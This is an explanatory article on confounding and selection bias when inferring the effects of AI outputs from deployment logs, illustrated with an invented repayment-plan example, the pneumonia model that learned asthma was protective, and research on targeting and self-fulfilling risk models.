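# Confounding When Attributing Observed Outcomes to AI Outputs in Deployment Data

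## What a deployment log shows and what it leaves out

Outcome attribution is the task of working out how much an AI output changed what later happened to a person. The task comes up whenever an AI system gives advice in ordinary use, such as when a chatbot suggests a way to pay off a debt, a judge receives a risk score, or a coding assistant proposes a patch. The usual data source is the deployment log, a record of contexts, AI outputs, human actions and outcomes collected while people use the system.

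Logs are large and cheap to collect, and they describe real use, but they don't come from a designed experiment. People who follow a piece of advice tend to differ from people who ignore it, and those differences often affect the outcome too. A confounder is a factor that influences both the exposure (here, following the advice) and the outcome. The tools for thinking about confounding come mostly from medicine and economics, where researchers encountered the problem long before chatbot logs existed.

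### From context to outcome

A log entry covers a chain of four stages: a context (who the person is, what they asked, and what the system had to go on), an AI output, a human decision about what to do with that output, and a later outcome. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that anyone evaluating an automated decision system should study this whole chain, because a system can predict accurately without improving anyone's life. Often the output fails to affect the outcome because of what happens at the human stage. The paper cites a large pilot in which caseworkers gained access to a tool that suggested the best job programme for each client. The caseworkers largely ignored the tool, so its suggestions could do little to change outcomes, however good they were.

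Confounding arises because some factors affect more than one step in the chain. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) diagram the case in which users choose their own language model, with arrows from the user's hidden state to both the choice of model and the outcome. For example, a reader who likes short prose may pick a model known for brevity and also rate its summaries higher. In coding, the difficulty of the repository may affect both which assistant a developer uses and whether the patch works. The diagram has no arrow from the hidden state to the text of the output once the context and the model are fixed. That assumption is reasonable for a single, self-contained request, but it generally fails in a long conversation, where the user's state shapes each new prompt and, through it, each new answer.

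The content of an output can also share a cause with the outcome. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, imagine a chatbot that gives more factual answers to homework questions than to questions about relationships. If people doing homework also use the chatbot more, factual answers will be correlated with high engagement, and a developer may conclude that relationship advice needs more facts even if adding them would not increase engagement.

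Confounding can also make the AI look worse than it is. *Echoes of AI* (2025), a study of how coding assistants affect software maintenance, raises the possibility that developers who are weaker at Java prefer to use an assistant and stronger ones avoid it. If so, a simple comparison of code written with and without AI would partly compare weaker programmers with stronger ones.

A confounder can also be temporary. Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *Event-Time Confounding Under Bursty Human Dynamics*, used a commercial panel that links chatbot use, browsing and search to estimate how much extra Google searching follows an AI answer. People tend to question a chatbot during a busy spell, such as planning a trip, that also produces searches of its own. The study therefore identified moments when the same person had been browsing about as much but had received no AI answer. These moments reproduced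 76% of the apparent increase in searching (95% interval 64% to 88%). That figure covers only answers that came after recent browsing, 4.5% of those in the panel, so it can't be used as a general discount rate for logs. A second result applies more widely. Comparing each answer with other users who had been similarly active over the previous 30 days left the confounding almost unchanged, at 75%, because a person's usual activity does not show what they are doing at the moment.

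Confounding also affects outcomes at the level of institutions. Many American courts use risk scores to help decide whom to release before trial. Liu and colleagues point out that courts often adopted these scores during a wider movement to reform prosecution, so it is hard to tell how much of any fall in the jail population the scores caused.

### The repayment plan: an invented example

Some figures make the problem easier to see. The ones below are invented.

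A company's AI assistant suggests a repayment plan to 10,000 people who are behind on their bills. Each person either follows the plan (adherence) or decides against it (override). Success means the account is up to date after six months.

Half of these people are "organized", and 80% of them follow the plan. Their chance of success is 70% without the plan and 75% with it. The other half are "strained", with little spare money or time. 20% of them follow the plan, and their chance of success is 30% without it and 35% with it.

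Every person in the example has two potential outcomes, Y(1) if they follow the plan and Y(0) if they do not. Only one of the two happens, so analysts generally cannot determine the effect on a single person, Y(1) − Y(0), and estimate averages instead. An average can hide opposite effects on different people. Hernán and Robins (2024), in the standard textbook *Causal Inference*, describe an imaginary family of 20 in which a heart transplant would kill six members and save six others, for an average effect of zero.

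The analyst also has to specify exactly which average effect to estimate. This quantity is called the estimand. For the repayment plan, it is the average effect on six-month success, across all 10,000 people, of following the plan compared with not following it. Because the example is invented, we know that 55% would succeed if everyone followed the plan and 50% would succeed if nobody did. The effect is therefore 5 percentage points, and it is the same for organized and strained people.

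Here is what actually happens to the 10,000:

| Group | People | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organized, followed | 4,000 | 3,000 | 75% |
| Strained, followed | 1,000 | 350 | 35% |
| **All who followed** | **5,000** | **3,350** | **67%** |
| Organized, did not follow | 1,000 | 700 | 70% |
| Strained, did not follow | 4,000 | 1,200 | 30% |
| **All who did not follow** | **5,000** | **1,900** | **38%** |

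The company's log has no column for "organized" or "strained", so the analyst sees only the two rows in bold. Followers succeed 67% of the time and non-followers 38%. This 29-point gap is nearly six times the true effect.

The other 24 points would have separated the two groups even if no plan had existed. Without it, 2,800 of the 4,000 organized followers (70%) and 300 of the 1,000 strained followers (30%) would have succeeded, for a total of 3,100 out of 5,000, or 62%. The people who did not follow the plan had a success rate of 38%, which is 24 points lower. Following the plan added 5 points to the followers' success rate.

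The same sum works in general. Write A = 1 for people who followed and A = 0 for people who did not, and let E stand for an average over the group named after the bar:

E[Y | A=1] − E[Y | A=0] = (E[Y(1) | A=1] − E[Y(0) | A=1]) + (E[Y(0) | A=1] − E[Y(0) | A=0])

29 = (67 − 62) + (62 − 38) = 5 + 24

The first bracket on the right is the plan's effect on those who followed it, and the second is the difference that would have existed between the groups without the plan. A log provides the left-hand side but not the 62, because no one who followed the plan also went six months without it.

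### Three conditions for reading an effect off the data

A comparison within observed data sometimes equals the causal effect. Hernán and Robins set out three conditions for this, which they describe as "often heroic". *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) restates these conditions for the human ratings that developers use to train language models.

**Consistency** requires that the recorded outcome of a person who followed the plan be that person's potential outcome under "following the plan", Y(1). But "following" can cover different things. One customer might sign up on the first day and pay every month, while another joins in month four and pays half. The company might also update the assistant halfway through the period, so that it suggests a different plan. If these versions have different effects, Y(1) has no single meaning. Hernán and Robins illustrate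 this with transplants by surgeons of unequal skill. The definition of a potential outcome also assumes that one person's result does not depend on what other people do. That assumption would fail if so many people followed the plan that the company's helpline could not keep up.

**No unmeasured confounding.** Among people who look alike in the log, following the plan must be unrelated to the potential outcomes. The repayment log violates this condition because organized and strained people look alike in it but differ in how often they follow the plan and how often they succeed. Random assignment would ensure the condition holds. Without it, no test on the log can confirm the condition, since a test would need the outcomes that followers would have had without the plan, so the analyst has to argue for it from knowledge of the field.

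**Overlap** requires that every kind of case had some chance of each option. The chance of a particular exposure, given what was known at the time, is called its propensity. In the example, the propensity to follow the plan is 0.8 for organized people and 0.2 for strained people, so overlap holds. If every organized person had followed the plan, there would be no data on how organized people do without it. Unlike the condition on confounding, overlap can be checked, at least for factors in the log. It is very hard to satisfy with free text. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that the "treatment" is then a whole prompt together with its responses, and that often at most one user scores a given combination.

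Overlap also depends on the estimand. The assistant suggested the plan to all 10,000 people, so the propensity of receiving the suggestion was 1. The log therefore has no comparison group for the effect of *showing* the plan, as opposed to following it, and adding columns would not create one.

Logs also commonly leave out propensities. According to Athey and colleagues, technology firms do not routinely record them because calculating them for a large catalogue takes a lot of computation, and many algorithms draw an item without working out its probability. Many language-model services can return the probabilities of the words in an answer, but a developer has to request and store them. These probabilities describe only the system's output, and no software interface provides the probability that a particular customer will follow a particular piece of advice.

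Sources disagree about how strong a claim the three conditions can support. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) states that usage logs and deployment data support claims about correlation, and that a causal claim requires randomization. Hernán and Robins are more permissive, pointing out that much of what people know came without experiments, including the theory of plate tectonics and the fact that hot coffee burns. Both views hold that the log alone does not establish an effect, but they differ on whether adding outside knowledge ever can.

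### Outcomes that never reach the log

So far, the log has included all 10,000 outcomes. Real logs have gaps, which cause a separate problem called selection bias. *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* (Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, 2004) distinguishes it from confounding by causal structure. Confounding occurs when the exposure and the outcome share a cause. Selection bias occurs when the analysis keeps only certain cases, and whether a case is kept depends on both the exposure and the outcome, or on causes of them.

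To see the difference, suppose for this paragraph only that the company in the repayment example passes failing accounts that are not on the plan to a debt collector, and half of those accounts then drop out of its log. Of the 3,100 people who did not follow the plan and failed, 1,550 are now missing from the log. That leaves 1,900 successes among 3,450 non-followers, or 55%, against the same 67% for followers. The gap has shrunk from 29 points to 12 although nobody behaved differently. The smaller gap happens to be closer to the truth, because the missing failures make the non-followers look better while confounding makes the followers look better. An analyst cannot count on two errors partly cancelling out. Random assignment would not remove the error from missing accounts because, as Hernán and colleagues stress, people drop out after the randomization.

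Researchers use the term "selective labels" for data in which a human decision determines which outcomes are observed. The usual example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases that defendant. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that unrecorded factors may affect both the decision and the outcome. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that this can happen because a judge may have information that the algorithm's data lacks. Released defendants may therefore differ from detained ones even when their files are identical.

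With chatbots, outcomes are missing mostly because users don't bother to report them. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant inside Google. The 372 developers in their sample had about 6,300 conversations, with some 36,000 turns in total. They gave a thumbs up or down to about 200 turns (0.6%), spread over 2% of conversations. The few users who do rate are unlikely to be typical. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which draws on thumbs ratings of Anthropic's Claude, cautions that users may be more inclined to rate exchanges that went notably well or badly.

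### Why a bigger log does not help

Collecting more data would not correct the 29-point gap, and in a sense it would make matters worse, because the confidence interval would narrow around the wrong value. By the usual formula, a log of 40 people split evenly between followers and others would give a 95% interval from about −1 to 59 points, which is too wide to be useful for most purposes but contains the true value of 5. With 10,000 people the interval would run from about 27 to 31, and with a million from 28.8 to 29.2. An analyst who took that last interval at face value would have no reason to suspect that the estimate was wrong.

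Error bars of this kind measure only how much the figure would vary by chance if a different group of people had used the same system. Hernán and colleagues write that a larger sample shrinks chance associations but not structural ones. The next million customers will include organized and strained people in the same proportions, and each group will follow the plan at the same rate as before.

Even with unlimited rows of the same kind, a log could establish the 67% and 38% success rates exactly but not the plan's effect. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the plan raised success by 29 points. If the followers would have reached 67% anyway, it had no effect. If they would have reached 70% without it, the plan lowered their success rate by 3 points.

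Selection behaves in a similar way. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) showed that the error of a sample average is the product of three terms: the correlation between a person's answer and whether that answer gets recorded, a term for the share of the population missing from the data, and the spread of the answers. Before the 2016 US presidential election, surveys suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. In a sample of 1% of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, that correlation would produce an error of about 2.5 percentage points (0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5), the same size as the typical error of a random sample of 400 people.

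## The pneumonia model that learned asthma was protective

The unrecorded confounder was a customer trait in the repayment example, but it was a treatment in a well-known medical case. During the 1990s, doctors and computer scientists in Pittsburgh trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and one model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the case. Rich Caruana, the lead author, had trained neural networks for the original project.

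### Deciding whom to send home

The project aimed to cut costs without harming patients. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reports that hospital care for pneumonia cost roughly 18 to 28 times as much as home care. Many patients also recover well at home. A model would use information available around the time of arrival to estimate each patient's probability of death. Doctors could then admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients as outpatients.

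The larger of the project's two datasets covers 14,199 adults with pneumonia who were discharged from 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. It has 46 features per patient, ranging from age and asthma to blood tests and chest X-rays. Of these patients, 1,542 (10.86%) died.

All the patients were hospital inpatients. *Using the Future to "Sort Out" the Present* (Caruana, Baluja and Mitchell, 1995) nonetheless suggested that doctors might consider outpatient care for those a model ranked as least likely to die. This assumes that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) stated that assumption explicitly, and *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and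 colleagues, 1995) had already listed it as a limitation of its own work.

### Where the asthma rule came from

Ambrosino and colleagues used a program that produces if-then rules, such as one that predicts low risk for anyone under 23 whose blood oxygen is above a certain level. Caruana and colleagues report that the rule-based system learned HasAsthma(x) ⇒ LowerRisk(x) on one of the pneumonia datasets, meaning that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than pneumonia patients in general.

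Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than average. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment more than offset the added risk. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

Asthma confounds the effect of intensive care on death, because it makes intensive care more likely and pneumonia more dangerous. None of the 46 features records which treatment a patient received, so a model trained on them has to combine the danger asthma adds and the benefit of intensive care in a single estimate for it.

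The missing treatment column also means that the intensive-care explanation is based on medical knowledge, not an analysis of these records. Caruana and colleagues don't report how many asthmatic patients went to intensive care. Their explanation is convincing, but other causes may have contributed. For example, if doctors admitted asthmatic patients whose pneumonia was too mild for them to admit anyone else, the asthmatics in an inpatient dataset would have a lower death rate even with identical care.

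### Why the test set looked fine

The standard check on a predictive model is to see how well it predicts cases held back from training. The Pittsburgh group picked 9,847 patients at random for training and kept the other 4,352 for testing. The project's doctors wanted a survival rate of about 99% among patients labelled low-risk, and one of the rule sets that Ambrosino and colleagues tested met that standard. It labelled 1,521 of the test patients (35%) low-risk, and 15 of them died.

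The 99% survival rate is for patients treated in hospital. All 1,521 had received hospital care, and those with asthma had presumably received the same intensive care as the asthmatics in the training set. The rate therefore doesn't show that hospitals can safely send home a third of their pneumonia patients.

Testing on held-out data would not reveal the confounding in the repayment log either. If an analyst trained a model on a random half of the customers, the other half would show the same gap between followers and non-followers, apart from random variation, even though most of that gap comes from confounding.

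A test set can be used to check estimates of E[Y | X], the death rate among patients with features X under the care they actually received. The admission decision also depends on E[Y(home) | X], the death rate if the same patients were sent home. In this dataset the propensity for home treatment was zero, so overlap fails for every patient.

If an expert corrects the model by giving asthmatic patients a high risk score, its predictions on the test set will get slightly worse, because the asthmatic patients in that set probably did die less often than other patients.

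Data on outpatients would help only partly. *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (1997) uses data on 14,199 inpatients to sort patients into five risk classes, then validates the classes on other groups, including one of 2,287 inpatients and outpatients. Such data show what happens to some patients at home, but doctors chose those patients and would have been reluctant to include anyone they considered fragile. Cooper and colleagues thought it would be unethical to randomize patients between hospital and home, and suggested instead randomizing which doctors had access to the model.

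Whether the asthma pattern is a mistake depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the original model correct for actuarial use but in need of repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know how many people will die given the care they normally get, while a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to predict what will happen to that patient under a particular treatment.

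### The neural network that never reached patients

The neural networks were strong candidates for the project's planned clinical trial because they were the most accurate models. Caruana and colleagues measure accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen survivor. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On one dataset, the neural network scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a fixed weight.

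That dataset was apparently the smaller one, the 2,287 patients Cooper and colleagues described in 2005. The models there had to predict severe complications and some intensive-care admissions as well as deaths. The network's lead was only about 0.02 on the larger dataset of 14,199 inpatients.

The team chose logistic regression anyway because they worried about what else the network might have learned. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, and the logistic regression had learned the same pattern. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example of pregnant women, who might also appear to be at low risk because they receive aggressive treatment. Anyone can read the weight on "pregnant" in a logistic regression and change it, but the 1997 network had about 600 weights, and no single weight shows how a feature affects the prediction.

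The neural network therefore never guided anyone's care and harmed no patient. The harm to people with asthma was only predicted, and the published accounts contain no estimate of how many the network would have sent home.

### The pattern returns in a readable model

Two decades later Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of model on the 14,199 inpatients. A generalized additive model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, and their version also includes contributions from some pairs of features:

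log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Here p is the probability of death, β₀ sets the overall level, and each fⱼ is a curve learned from the data. The pneumonia model has 46 curves for single features and 10 terms for pairs of features, and a doctor can view each as a graph. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846). Random forests are also much harder to interpret.

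The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, as did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which researchers had not flagged in the 1990s project. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also receive earlier and more aggressive care, and they call for further investigation. In an AAAS abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana says that the 1990s network probably learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed them because the rule-based system had produced no rules about those conditions.

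*The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) estimated the size of these patterns in the same dataset. After adjustment for the other recorded features, the odds of death were more than 30% lower with a history of chest pain, 20% lower with asthma and 18% lower with chronic lung disease.

A 20% reduction in the odds would lower a patient's predicted risk of death from 10.9% to 8.9%, which is still far too high to send the patient home. The reduction matters more near the cut-off for sending patients home. If doctors sent home everyone with a predicted risk below 1%, it would move a patient from 1.2% to just under the cut-off, and that patient's risk without hospital care could be much higher than either figure.

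### Four repairs and what they leave unsolved

Caruana and colleagues name several ways to repair a model that has learned the asthma pattern. All of them change the scores, but none provides the risk that an asthmatic patient would face at home.

One option is to drop the asthma feature and retrain. The model then gives an asthmatic patient the same risk score as anyone else with the same remaining features, which is still too low if asthma makes untreated pneumonia more dangerous. The model may also relearn part of the pattern, because the dataset includes wheezing and a count of each patient's other diseases, which includes asthma.

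An expert can instead edit the model, by changing the asthma weight in a logistic regression or by deleting or redrawing the asthma graph in an additive model. Setting asthma's contribution to zero again treats it as harmless. A positive value correctly raises the predicted risk, but the expert has to choose its size without any evidence from these records.

Retraining without the asthmatic patients removes their unusually good outcomes from the data. It also leaves the model with no information about asthma, so it would score a new asthmatic patient as if they didn't have asthma. A hospital using this model would need a separate policy for asthmatic patients, such as leaving the decision to the doctor.

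The crudest repair is to relabel every asthmatic patient in the training data as having died. The model will then give people with asthma very high scores and doctors will admit them, which is probably the safer mistake. However, the score no longer represents a probability of death, a problem Caruana and colleagues acknowledge, and it does little to identify the sickest asthmatic patients. The false labels may also raise the scores of other people who wheeze. Unnecessary admission can also cause harm, because hospitals are dangerous places for patients with weak immune systems.

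Someone also has to notice the problem before it can be repaired. A readable model makes this easier, but the asthma pattern stood out because it contradicted what doctors believed. Suppose good care halves the risk from another condition but still leaves it above average. The graph would show a raised risk, as doctors expect, so they would have little reason to question it, even though it would understate the danger of sending those patients home.

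### Treatment thresholds in risk curves

Confounding by treatment can be easier to spot for measurements such as blood pressure. Clinical guidelines often use round-number thresholds, so patients on either side of one may receive different care even though their underlying risk is almost the same. Lengerich and colleagues simulated how this affects death rates in hospital data. The risk curve jumps suddenly when doctors follow a badly placed threshold strictly. If they follow it loosely, the curve can rise to a peak and then fall, even if the untreated risk would have kept rising.

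They then looked for both shapes in additive models of real patients. To detect a jump, they replace it with a straight line and compare how well the original and altered curves fit the outcomes. To detect a fall, they look for points where the slope changes direction. They ignore U-shaped curves, because many measurements have a healthy middle range.

In the pneumonia data, mortality rises steeply as blood urea nitrogen, a marker of kidney function, increases from 30 to 40 mg/dL, and then levels off. Patients with creatinine above 5 mg/dL survive more often, even though that level indicates advanced kidney disease. Risk is also abruptly higher below a systolic blood pressure of 80. Lengerich and colleagues interpret this as a sign that clinicians treat patients according to a threshold, but the direction is puzzling because effective treatment that starts below 80 should lower the risk there.

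Their stronger evidence comes from MIMIC, a set of intensive-care databases that covers three decades at one hospital system. The latest version, with 76,540 hospitalizations, includes data on treatments. The risk of death rises as blood sodium climbs above the normal range of 135 to 145 mEq/L, but it starts to fall at 150. Patients above 155 have a lower risk than patients at 145. The fall coincides with greater use of water and electrolyte replacement. For creatinine, the risk peaks between 3 and 5 mg/dL, and the use of continuous dialysis increases sharply at 3 and again at 6. A hospital that used these curves to decide who needs treatment could withdraw it from the patients who benefit most.

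Lengerich and colleagues suggest that wider use of dialysis could help patients with lower creatinine. The curves alone cannot establish this, because some people with very high creatinine have been on dialysis for years and may be less acutely ill than someone whose kidneys have just begun to fail. They also say that definitive causal claims will need prospective studies, and that some apparent jumps may reflect sparse data. Where a threshold is known and doctors follow it closely, comparing patients just above and just below it can serve as a natural experiment.

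## Deciding whether to predict an outcome or estimate the effect of acting

The Pittsburgh models predicted which patients would die under the usual hospital care, but doctors needed to predict which would die if cared for at home. This kind of mix-up is common with deployment data because several questions sound similar but have different answers.

### Four questions that sound alike

Suppose, for this section, that the company in the repayment example can tell organized customers from strained ones. X stands for what the company knows about a person when it makes a decision, which here is just whether the person is organized or strained.

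A forecast under current practice, E[Y | X], estimates what will happen if everyone carries on as before. In the repayment log, 3,700 of the 5,000 organized customers succeed (74%), as do 1,550 of the 5,000 strained ones (31%). The finance department can use these rates to estimate how much money will come in. But these rates are a poor guide to who can do without the plan, because the 74% includes the benefit to the 4,000 organized customers who followed it.

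A prediction under intervention, E[Y(a) | X], is the expected outcome if people with features X took action a. For organized customers it is 75% with the plan and 70% without it, and for strained customers it is 35% and 30%. Such predictions help a company decide whether someone needs help, since a customer with a 98% chance of success without the plan has almost nothing to gain from it. They can mislead a company that has to ration help, because a customer with only a 30% chance of success without the plan may or may not have a better chance with it.

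Rationing requires an estimate of the effect of acting, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], which is 5 points in both groups. This figure would mislead a company deciding whether to launch the assistant, because customers gain nothing from a plan they ignore.

For the launch decision, the company needs the effect of showing the recommendation, E[Y(shown) − Y(not shown) | X]. Following the plan raises success by 5 points. If customers can get the plan only through the assistant, and seeing it without following it changes nothing, then showing it raises success by 4 points among organized customers, 80% of whom follow it, and by 1 point among strained customers, 20% of whom follow it. A strained customer deciding whether to follow the plan needs the 5-point effect of following it, not the 1-point effect of showing it.

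*Just Trial Once* (2025) points out that in trials of decision-support software, researchers often randomize who gets the software but not the predictions it makes. They learn the effect of deploying one version with one set of users, but developers update such software frequently. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) uses an earlier trial to calculate limits on a new version's effect, assuming that a correct prediction leads to outcomes no worse than an incorrect one. The method also assumes that predictions don't change what the correct answer is, which is reasonable for a diagnosis but doubtful for a forecast of whether someone will repay a debt.

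### When a forecast is enough

Some decisions don't require a causal estimate. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares a policymaker deciding whether to hold a rain dance during a drought with one who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Only the first needs to know what causes rain, because the second can decide from a forecast.

They write the payoff as π(X₀, Y), where X₀ is the action and Y is the outcome, here rain. Changing the action changes the payoff by

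dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X₀)

An umbrella doesn't affect rain, so ∂Y/∂X₀ is zero and the second part disappears. That leaves the direct benefit of carrying an umbrella, which depends on whether it rains, which a forecast can predict. A rain dance has no direct benefit, so its whole value depends on the causal term ∂Y/∂X₀.

Their real example is hip and knee replacement. The operation is painful and takes months to recover from, so it makes little sense for someone who will die soon afterwards. Kleinberg and colleagues took 98,090 Medicare patients who had the surgery in 2010, trained a model on two-thirds of them and tested it on the rest. Overall, 4.2% died between one and twelve months after surgery, but among the tenth with the highest predicted risk the figure was 24%. In a simulation, they gave those patients' operations to lower-risk people who qualified but had not had one. Across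 Medicare, this would avert 10,512 futile operations a year but would also postpone surgery for 38,533 high-risk patients who would have lived.

A forecast is enough here only if surgery has little effect on later survival and high-risk patients don't get an unusually large benefit from it. Kleinberg and colleagues excluded deaths in the first month, which the operation itself may have caused. They also checked signs of need, such as visits for joint pain, and found that they did not vary significantly with predicted risk. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, since no one measured the benefit itself.

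They also list bail as a prediction problem. A judge needs to know how likely a defendant is to commit a crime if released. This is a prediction under intervention, and the selective labels problem still applies.

### Ranking by risk and ranking by benefit

Organizations with limited help to offer often give it to the people with the worst predicted outcomes. Suppose the repayment company can also offer a call with a human adviser, but has time to call only one of three customers. These figures are invented too:

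| Customer | Success without call | Success with call | Risk rank | Gain | Benefit rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 12% | 1 | 2 points | 3 |
| Ben | 50% | 70% | 2 | 20 points | 1 |
| Chloe | 85% | 90% | 3 | 5 points | 2 |

Ana is at the highest risk but gains the least from a call, perhaps because she has no income to budget with. A perfectly accurate risk model would still direct the call to her, even though calling Ben would do ten times as much good.

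*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) reports a similar pattern in a field experiment at the City University of New York. In 2017 the university randomly assigned half of 25,167 students to receive texts and emails reminding them to renew their financial-aid applications. The reminders raised the share who filed by the deadline from 37% to 43%.

The study then used the randomized data to estimate what would have happened if the university had reminded only half the students. Reminding those least likely to file would have raised the overall rate from 36.5% to about 38.5%, which is less than a third of the gain from reminding everyone and worse than choosing at random. Reminding those with the highest estimated effects from a reminder would have raised it to 41.2%. The reminders apparently worked best on students who were already close to filing.

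The best-performing targeting rule was based on the assumption that a reminder multiplies every student's odds of filing by the same amount. If that amount were 1.3, a student with a 50% chance of filing would rise to about 57%, while students at 5% or 95% would gain only about one percentage point. The rule therefore favours students with middling chances of filing, and Athey and colleagues estimate that using it to choose half the students for reminders achieves around 75% of the full benefit.

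Targeting by risk can work. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) reanalysed five randomized trials, which tested cash grants, job training, smaller school classes and two medical treatments. In most of them, people at higher risk seemed to benefit somewhat more, and targeting by risk tended to do better than chance, although the confidence intervals overlapped. Targeting by estimated effect clearly beat targeting by risk only in the class size trial. The other datasets apparently had too few people, or too little information about each person, to predict who would benefit.

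When Sharma and Wilder let the targeting rule use information from people's actual outcomes, targeting by effect did better than targeting by risk in all five trials. It generally stayed ahead even after they selectively removed data to imitate confounding. No real policymaker has this outcome information in advance, so these results are closer to an upper limit on what better data could achieve. An organization may decide on principle to help the worst-off first, but it should present that policy as prioritizing need, since the risk score is not evidence that those people gain most.

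### Risk models with treatment already in the data

Medical risk models usually come from records of patients who received a mixture of treatments. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) describes "causal blind spots" in three common ways of handling those treatments.

Developers can include the treatment as a predictor. The PREDICT model, built from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, estimates the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease and uses blood-pressure medication as one of its inputs. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes the medication, with particular blood-pressure and cholesterol readings, it estimates a risk of 15%. Changing the medication input to "no" lowers the estimate to 11%. It would be dangerous for her to stop taking the drug on that basis, because people on medication often have a history of high blood pressure,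 which the model leaves out.

Another approach is to train the model only on patients who had the treatment, or only on those who didn't. A PREDICT model trained on people without medication would again give the woman a risk of about 11%, because those people tend to be healthier than she is. This restriction is common. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted death among patients on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. All 58 included only patients who had received ECMO, yet 11 aimed to help doctors decide whether to start it.

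If developers ignore treatment, their model predicts risk under current care. The asthma error in the pneumonia data arose this way. The same problem affects QRISK3, a model that British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins. Some people in its data started taking statins after their risk was first assessed, so a low score may partly reflect treatment that a new patient has not yet received.

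Adding predictors can make an estimate of a treatment's effect worse if the treatment affects those predictors. One British study of COVID-19 deaths adjusted for respiratory disease, which smoking can cause, so its estimate left out part of the harm of smoking. Smokers appeared to be at lower risk. Some policymakers concluded that smoking was protective, and France nearly left smokers out of its shielding policies.

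van Geloven and colleagues recommend developing models for prediction under intervention whenever the purpose is to guide treatment. Developers then have to state which treatment each risk assumes and use causal methods to adjust for confounders. The confounders need not be the same variables that a doctor enters when using the model.

Interventions also make such a model harder to test. If a hospital phones patients after discharge to prevent readmission, for example, its ordinary records can't show how well the model predicts readmission without a call. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) notes that the control group of a randomized trial provides an unbiased test, and proposes a way to reweight the treated group so researchers can use its data too.

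### How an accurate model can harm patients

Hospitals often monitor a deployed model by checking that it still separates high-risk from low-risk patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) proved that a model can pass this check because it has harmed people.

Their example is a cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients and wants to reduce overtreatment. It builds a model to predict six-month survival and decides to treat only patients with a good prognosis. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse prognosis, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these are the patients the treatment was helping.

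In this case, using invented figures, 100 patients have a slow-growing tumour and 100 have a fast-growing one. Radiotherapy makes no difference to survival with the slow-growing tumour but raises it from 20% to 40% with the fast-growing one.

| | Before: everyone treated | After: only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at six months, slow-growing | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Alive at six months, fast-growing | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
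| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

With only two kinds of patient, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours and the share of deaths that occurred among patients with fast-growing tumours. Before deployment, both shares are 60%. Afterwards they are 75% (60 of 80 survivors) and 67% (80 of 120 deaths). The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, so the model appears to have improved even though 20 more people have died.

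The proof covers a simple setting. The model uses one yes-or-no feature, which divides patients into two groups. The hospital used to treat either everyone or no one, and now treats only patients whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold, which only one group exceeds. The mix of patients stays the same, and each group contains some patients with each outcome. Under these conditions, the model's AUC will stay the same or rise after deployment if treatment doesn't make the predicted outcome less likely in either group. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises in this way. Such a model is also harmful if the new policy withdraws treatment from a group that benefited or gives it to a group that it hurts. The result doesn't depend on the model's accuracy before deployment.

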